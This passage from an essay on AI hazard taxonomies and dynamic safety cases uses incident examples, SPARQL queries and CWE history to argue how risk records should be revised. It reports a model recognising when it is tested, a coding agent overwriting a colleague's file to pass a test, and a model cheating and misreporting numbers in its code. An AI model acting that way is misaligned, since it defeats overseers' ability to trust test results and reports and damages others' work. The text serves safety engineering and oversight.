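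*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model often said that it was being tested, so the organisation decided that it couldn't interpret its results. A schema that allowed only "pass" and "fail" couldn't have recorded this useful finding.

For the main problem, though, the word and the relation were both available. An engineer could have recorded "the model may recognise the test" as an undercutting defeater and linked it to every behavioural test in the file. The schema probably does lack a field for the size and direction of the effect, and for many models nobody yet has a reliable number to enter.

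### A familiar heading

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company first understood its July 2026 incident primarily as a security issue and later concluded that misaligned model behaviour had driven it.

MIT's taxonomy has headings for both readings, and an event can easily fit both. But if a company applies MIT's rule of one subdomain per entry to its incident reports, whoever files a report will tend to choose the first plausible heading, and that heading often determines who investigates. A security team will try to find and fix the weakness that allowed the event, but it may have no reason to ask why the model acted as it did or whether it would do something similar elsewhere.

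The same thing can happen with the coding agent. Suppose it overwrites a colleague's file to make its own code pass a test. The support desk files the event as H1, unrequested data changes, restores the file from a backup and closes the case. Every entry is correct, but the "origin" entry, "agent's action", covers both a slip and a deliberate shortcut, and the company would need different safeguards for each.

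Researchers can make this mistake too. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a larger benchmark, it hardly ever seemed to cheat. The graders had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders. Peralice then looked more closely and found that Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its code. The schema already had a "cheating" category, and the graders had applied it correctly. No change to the schema would have stopped peralice from nearly relabelling the runs as "false alarm".

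### Could existing categories have been enough?

A defender of today's schemas can argue that none of these failures required a new one. Every one of them can be described in terms that already existed:

| Failure | Existing term | What a correct entry would have prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Bad code in training changes unrelated behaviour | Poor or poisoned training data | A check of the data, and tests of the agent's coding |
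| Nobody in an agent team looks after the whole | Multi-agent risks | A claim about teams, with little guidance on what to test |
| The model recognises a test | Undercutting defeater | A review of every claim that rests on the affected tests |
| A security heading hides misaligned behaviour | Security and misalignment, as separate headings | A second investigation |

The defence is strongest for the last two rows. Their terms were specific enough for someone to find the right next step, so the fault lay mainly with the people who kept the records, or with a rule that allowed only one label. Adding categories could make this worse, because a busy engineer would have more wrong labels to choose from.

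For agent teams, the defence is only partly right. The category "multi-agent risks" existed, and a company that took it seriously would at least have tested a team before using one. But the category covers both agents that secretly cooperate against their users and agents that each assume someone else has checked the program, and these hazards need very different tests. It also can't record which agents must interact for the harm to occur, which an engineer would need to know to prevent it.

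The defence is weakest for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues list poor data and deliberate poisoning among the ways it could arise in practice, and both were familiar hazards. However, a company that filed the bad code under either heading would probably have looked for bad code in the results, and the effect spread surprisingly far beyond code. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and address narrow systems. It is fairly safe to assume that bad coding examples will mainly harm the code of a system that only writes code, but that assumption fails for a model that also gives medical advice.

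Hindsight makes the defence look better than it is. Once people understand a failure, they can nearly always find an existing category for it, if only because some categories are as broad as "lack of capability or robustness". A fairer way to judge the defence would be to give engineers who hadn't heard the explanation an older schema and the first reports of each failure, then record which tests they decided to run next. The old categories would be good enough if the engineers' entries led them to ask a coding model about health.

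## How should the schema and the safety case change after a new failure?

When a company adds a hazard to its file after a failure, it also has to find out which of its old claims and tests the failure undermines. Suppose the company with the coding agent keeps supplier invoices on a file server and copies on a backup server, and both servers are short of space. One engineer asks an instance of the agent to delete every invoice that has a backup. In another office, a second engineer asks another instance to delete every backup whose original still exists.

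| Time | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Finds that every invoice has a backup | Finds that every backup has an original |
| 14:01 | Deletes the invoices, after its engineer confirms | Deletes the backups, after its engineer confirms |

Both copies are gone by 14:02. Each instance did what its engineer asked, had permission for every deletion and checked first. Human confirmation didn't help, because each engineer saw one sensible command.

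### Does this need a new hazard?

The company could accurately file the loss under H4, which covers requested changes that leave data incomplete or wrong. But the tests for H4 check whether one agent moves records properly, so an engineer who repeated them would find nothing wrong.

It is therefore worth adding a new entry, H5, for agents that each stay within their permissions but together destroy data. The company records H5 as a narrower kind of H4, so a count of H4 can still include it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* distinguishes miscoordination, a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, from conflict and collusion. H5 is miscoordination, which suggests a remedy other than retraining the agent, such as a lock that allows only one instance at a time to work on any set of copies.

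The file also needs a relation it didn't have, between agents and the copies they can delete. With that in place, a query can look for other pairs of agents that could do the same thing:

```sparql
SELECT ?agent1 ?agent2 ?data WHERE {
  ?agent1 ex:canDelete ?copy1 .   ?copy1 ex:isCopyOf ?data .
  ?agent2 ex:canDelete ?copy2 .   ?copy2 ex:isCopyOf ?data .
  FILTER (?agent1 != ?agent2 && ?copy1 != ?copy2)
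}
```

The query can't find copies that nobody has recorded as copies.

### Which claims and evidence to reopen

Of the company's five existing queries, only the first in this table reacts to H5. The tests are all recent and ran on the current version, so the others return nothing. The company has to write four more. (G10 is its claim that H4 is adequately controlled.)

| Query | Answer | What the company does |
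|---|---|---|
| Which hazards have no claim? | H5 | Writes G11, that H5 is adequately controlled |
| Which claims address a broader hazard than the new one? | G10 | Reopens it |
| Which tests behind those claims did not run several agents together? | All tests for G10 | Keeps them for single agents and adds new ones |
| Which hazard searches are older than the newest hazard? | The November search | Reopens the claim that the search was adequate |
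| Which claims rest on any of these? | G1, the top claim | Reopens it |

The third query needs a new field for the number of agents in a test. Every old record will have a blank in that field, so the query must include blanks, as with the version field.

Claims G4 and G5 can stay closed. G4 concerns the production server, where none of this happened. G5 is the claim that the agent rarely tries to make unrequested changes, and the 600 clean deletion episodes support it as well as before. Those episodes don't support G11, because each involved only one agent and the engineers counted only unrequested deletions.

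The new test needs some thought too. Suppose each instance waits a minute between checking and deleting, and the two start at random times within the same hour. They destroy both copies only if they start less than a minute apart. Otherwise the later one finds that the other copy has gone and deletes nothing. The chance of a loss is:

1 − (59/60)² ≈ 3.3%

If the company ran this pair of jobs every week, it would lose data about once every 30 weeks, but 30 test runs with random starting times would have a 36% chance of showing no problem. The engineers should instead start both instances at the same moment. They should also test whether the lock covers the check as well as the deletion, because if it covers only the deletion, each instance can still act on an outdated check.

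### Dynamic safety cases

Until now the company has revised its safety case after losing data. A dynamic safety case is one that the company updates as evidence comes in from the running system. Cârlan and colleagues proposed the approach for frontier models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Its basic tool is an indicator, a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold at which the claim needs another look. For the coding agent, the indicators might be:

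| Indicator | Threshold | Claim to review |
|---|---|---|
| Instances working on copies of the same data at once | 2 | G11 |
| Share of planted bad commands that reviewers confirm | 5% | G6 (a person stops unrequested changes) |
| Share of tasks on Windows | above the share in the tests | G5 |

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a shift in the data a system encounters may leave the system safe and still invalidate the measurements behind a safety threshold. More Windows work could likewise leave the agent safe, but it would invalidate the measurements behind G5.

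Dynamic assurance cases are older than frontier models. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) built them for an underwater vehicle and a currency trading system that reconfigure themselves, as described in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. Engineers write a partial case before deployment. Whenever conditions change, the software looks for a configuration that meets its requirements, verifies it and generates the evidence missing from the case. The vehicle, for example, must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres of its mission. If a sensor's rate changes and the software can't find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

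This is a good demonstration that software can keep a safety case up to date, but Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct. Before the invoices disappeared, the company had no requirement about two instances, so it had nothing to monitor. Later work has the same limit. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews several frameworks, including one for self-driving cars, and describes monitors that detect departures from engineers' design assumptions. These monitors can only check assumptions that someone has written down. Zhao's chatbot, which restored its old version when errors rose, is a closer match to a language model, but it was only a proof of concept.

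*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that safety cases have traditionally assumed a fairly stable system and people who manage each change, whereas AI agents may alter code, tools and workflows too fast for manual upkeep. It recommends tracking delegated authority, changed assumptions and "invalidation events". For H5, such an event occurred when the company first ran two instances, possibly months before any loss. Even a crude indicator, such as "number of instances with delete access", would have prompted a review in time without anyone having to foresee the invoices.

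### Attaching a doubt automatically

A monitor is more useful if its findings reach the safety case without waiting for somebody to read a log. One of the competency questions for OntoGSN, the ontology version of Goal Structuring Notation, asks how the goal "Attack Resistance" can receive a defeater once a file containing an adversarial sample appears. The company could do something similar when its monitor records two instances working on the same data:

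```sparql
INSERT {
  ex:D2  a               gsn:Goal ;
         gsn:statement   "Two agents can delete every copy" ;
         gsn:challenges  ?claim .
}
WHERE {
  ?log     a                 ex:OverlapLog ;
           ex:concerns       ?hazard .
  ?hazard  ex:isAddressedBy  ?claim .
}
```

The query looks for an overlap log, follows the link to its hazard (H5) and then to the claim (G11), and adds a defeater, which is a challenge to that claim. Because the defeater has a fixed name, a hundred logs produce only one defeater.

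In the toolkit from Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues, a user runs the query templates from a notebook, so the company would have to schedule this query. Someone still has to mark the challenge as true before G11 is "in doubt". A person should probably make that decision, since the overlap may have involved two harmless jobs. Like the SHACL check, the query depends on correct labels, so it would miss an overlap that the monitor mislabeled as a "storage fault".

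### How AIRO and MIT's repository changed

H5 fits into AIRO without changing the ontology's chain from risk source to impact. The ontology's history suggests that this will often be the case. Golpayegani and colleagues developed it while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and worked through seven versions of the text between April 2021 and July 2024. The core concepts and relations hardly changed, and most of the edits were to definitions taken from one article of the Act.

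The detailed categories were much less stable. They were originally part of AIRO, but AIRO became harder to reuse and manage as it grew, so the group moved them into a separate vocabulary, VAIR. When the EU dropped some purposes from the Act's high-risk list, the group deliberately kept them in VAIR. This protects old records that use those terms, but a program can't assume that a purpose in VAIR is still on the Act's list.

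The group recorded its edits but released no interim versions, because it wanted its first stable release to match the final law. A company can't skip interim versions of a safety case, because an auditor who investigates the lost invoices needs to see the hazard list as it stood when somebody approved the agent.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown much faster, from about 770 risks in 43 frameworks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in 74 in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The domain taxonomy also gained a subdomain for multi-agent risks. In the 2025 edition by Slattery and colleagues, this subdomain held 3% of the risks and appeared in 5% of the documents, or around 50 risks from three documents. That was enough to justify a category, and the agent-team failures of 2026 suggest it was a good decision. But annotators had to file any earlier incidents of this kind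 under other categories, so if a chart of multi-agent incidents climbs from zero, the new label may explain much of the rise.

### Two decades of software weaknesses

Software security has dealt with these problems for longer. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives every publicly known flaw in a product its own number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a 20-year-old list maintained by MITRE, describes the kinds of weakness that cause such flaws. A CVE entry is roughly like an incident record, and a CWE entry like a hazard such as H5.

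CWE keeps the numbers of deprecated entries, and MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of them lists 67 in version 5.0, from October 2026. One of them, CWE-71, covered a problem with one type of Apple file. MITRE decided that it was only an example of a more general weakness, deprecated it and referred readers to CWE-62. A program processing an old report that cites CWE-71 can therefore still look up what the number meant. MIT's taxonomy lacks this protection, since its numbers for fraud and cyberattacks have changed places.

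The deprecated entries in CWE also suggest that categories, which only group other entries, age worse than the weaknesses themselves. MITRE has deprecated 35 categories and 28 weaknesses, compared with totals of 396 and 956, so it has retired categories at about three times the rate of weaknesses. It removed several categories because they added unnecessary depth and complexity to the tree. The company should therefore attach claims and evidence to individual hazards and treat the groupings above them as disposable.

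MITRE deprecated another entry, which grouped weaknesses that can form part of a chain, because every weakness can. "Multi-agent risks" could become similarly uninformative as a category if most AI systems come to consist of several agents, which is a reason to record the number of agents in a separate field.

New technology doesn't require a new classification system. MITRE gave an ordinary number, CWE-1427, to prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads changes what the model does. MITRE also includes prompt injection in a view that collects weaknesses related to AI. The company could likewise keep H5 as one hazard and list it under both data loss and agent teams.

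The system's problem is how people use it. In *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*, Şimşek, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined more than 280,000 CVE records in the US National Vulnerability Database. In December 2024, 55% of them had a CWE label that was invalid, too general or missing. More than a quarter of all records carried only "Other" or "no info". One reason is that the database's staff choose from a shortlist of 130 weaknesses, while the full CWE has more than 940 and usually included a good match that the shortlist lacked.

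In 2019 MITRE began to mark some entries as prohibited or discouraged for labelling flaws. The database stopped using the prohibited ones, but Şimşek and colleagues found that few of the existing errors had been corrected. Their own program suggests replacements for prohibited labels, and its top ten suggestions included the right label in 65% of cases. It could save reviewers time, but it isn't accurate enough to replace them.

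An "other" category is still useful for the first report of a new failure, because the alternative is a wrong label. Each entry needs an owner and a date by which that person must reclassify it or propose a new hazard. Otherwise the entry can disappear from the statistics. MITRE (2022) left records labelled only "Other" or "no info" out of its annual ranking of dangerous weaknesses, so the ranking could not show a new kind of weakness filed under those labels.

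### What the law asks companies to report

Other companies could learn from the lost invoices if they heard about them, but reporting laws probably wouldn't help. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most capable models require the model's developer to report, not a company that uses the model, and they cover much more serious harm.

Even for events that qualify, the required report differs from a hazard record. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Reports under the EU's Code of Practice are much more detailed, covering the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the response, and a root cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed. An engineer could fill in most of a record for H5 from such a report.

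Neither has a field for the claims in the developer's safety case that the event contradicts. Adding one that lists the claims' identifiers would let a regulator see whether the developer had reopened them. Singer and colleagues say that California still has to decide how to sort the incident information it receives, and must make sure that enough information reaches the government. Shared hazard identifiers would help with the sorting, because two reports of the same kind of failure could carry the same code even if they described it in different words.

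### Revision against comparability

Every change to the categories makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Suppose the company records 40 incidents of H4 in 2026, before it adds H5. In 2027 it records 30 of H4 and 15 of H5. H4 seems to have fallen by a quarter. An engineer then rereads the 2026 incidents and finds that 12 of them were really H5:

| | 2026, as recorded | 2026, relabelled | 2027 |
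|---|---|---|---|
| H4, excluding H5 | 40 | 28 | 30 |
| H5 | no such entry | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 45 |

Both kinds of incident have become more common. Making H5 a narrower kind of H4 is useful because the total would have shown the overall rise without any rereading.

Relabelling old records unevenly can also create false trends. MITRE's *2021 CWE Top 25* (2021) reports that a weakness involving default permissions rose from 41st to 19th, and warns that the order in which staff relabelled old records may have affected the rankings. The company should relabel a whole year of records, or a random sample of them, and keep the original labels next to the new ones.

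None of this justifies delaying the addition of H5, because another pair of agents may start work tomorrow and a company can correct its statistics later. Changes to shared categories are less urgent and could come once or twice a year. MIT's team planned quarterly updates for 2025, but its version history lists only two releases that year.

### Who should decide

The existing projects make these decisions in different ways. Anyone can suggest a document for MIT's repository, and a small team decides whether to include it. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. Outsiders can also submit entries to CWE, and MITRE's staff then edit them. AIRO's developers had to persuade a W3C community group, which works by consensus, to extend its privacy vocabulary to AI. Consensus is slower, but it gives people with different interests a chance to object before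 a category becomes standard.

A company that loses its invoices should be free to add a hazard the same day, without waiting for consensus, under its own identifier and with a link to the nearest shared category. An outside body could review additions from many companies and decide which should become shared categories. Merging or deleting hazards needs more caution, and someone outside the company should approve it, because having fewer categories can make a company's record look better, as it does with the Good-Turing estimate.

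Reopening a claim should also be easier than closing it. Any engineer or monitor should be able to reopen G10 by recording a reason. Only someone who didn't write the claim should be able to close it again, and they should have to name the new evidence. False alarms will sometimes delay a release. The company can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the review, as long as a missed deadline leaves the claim open.
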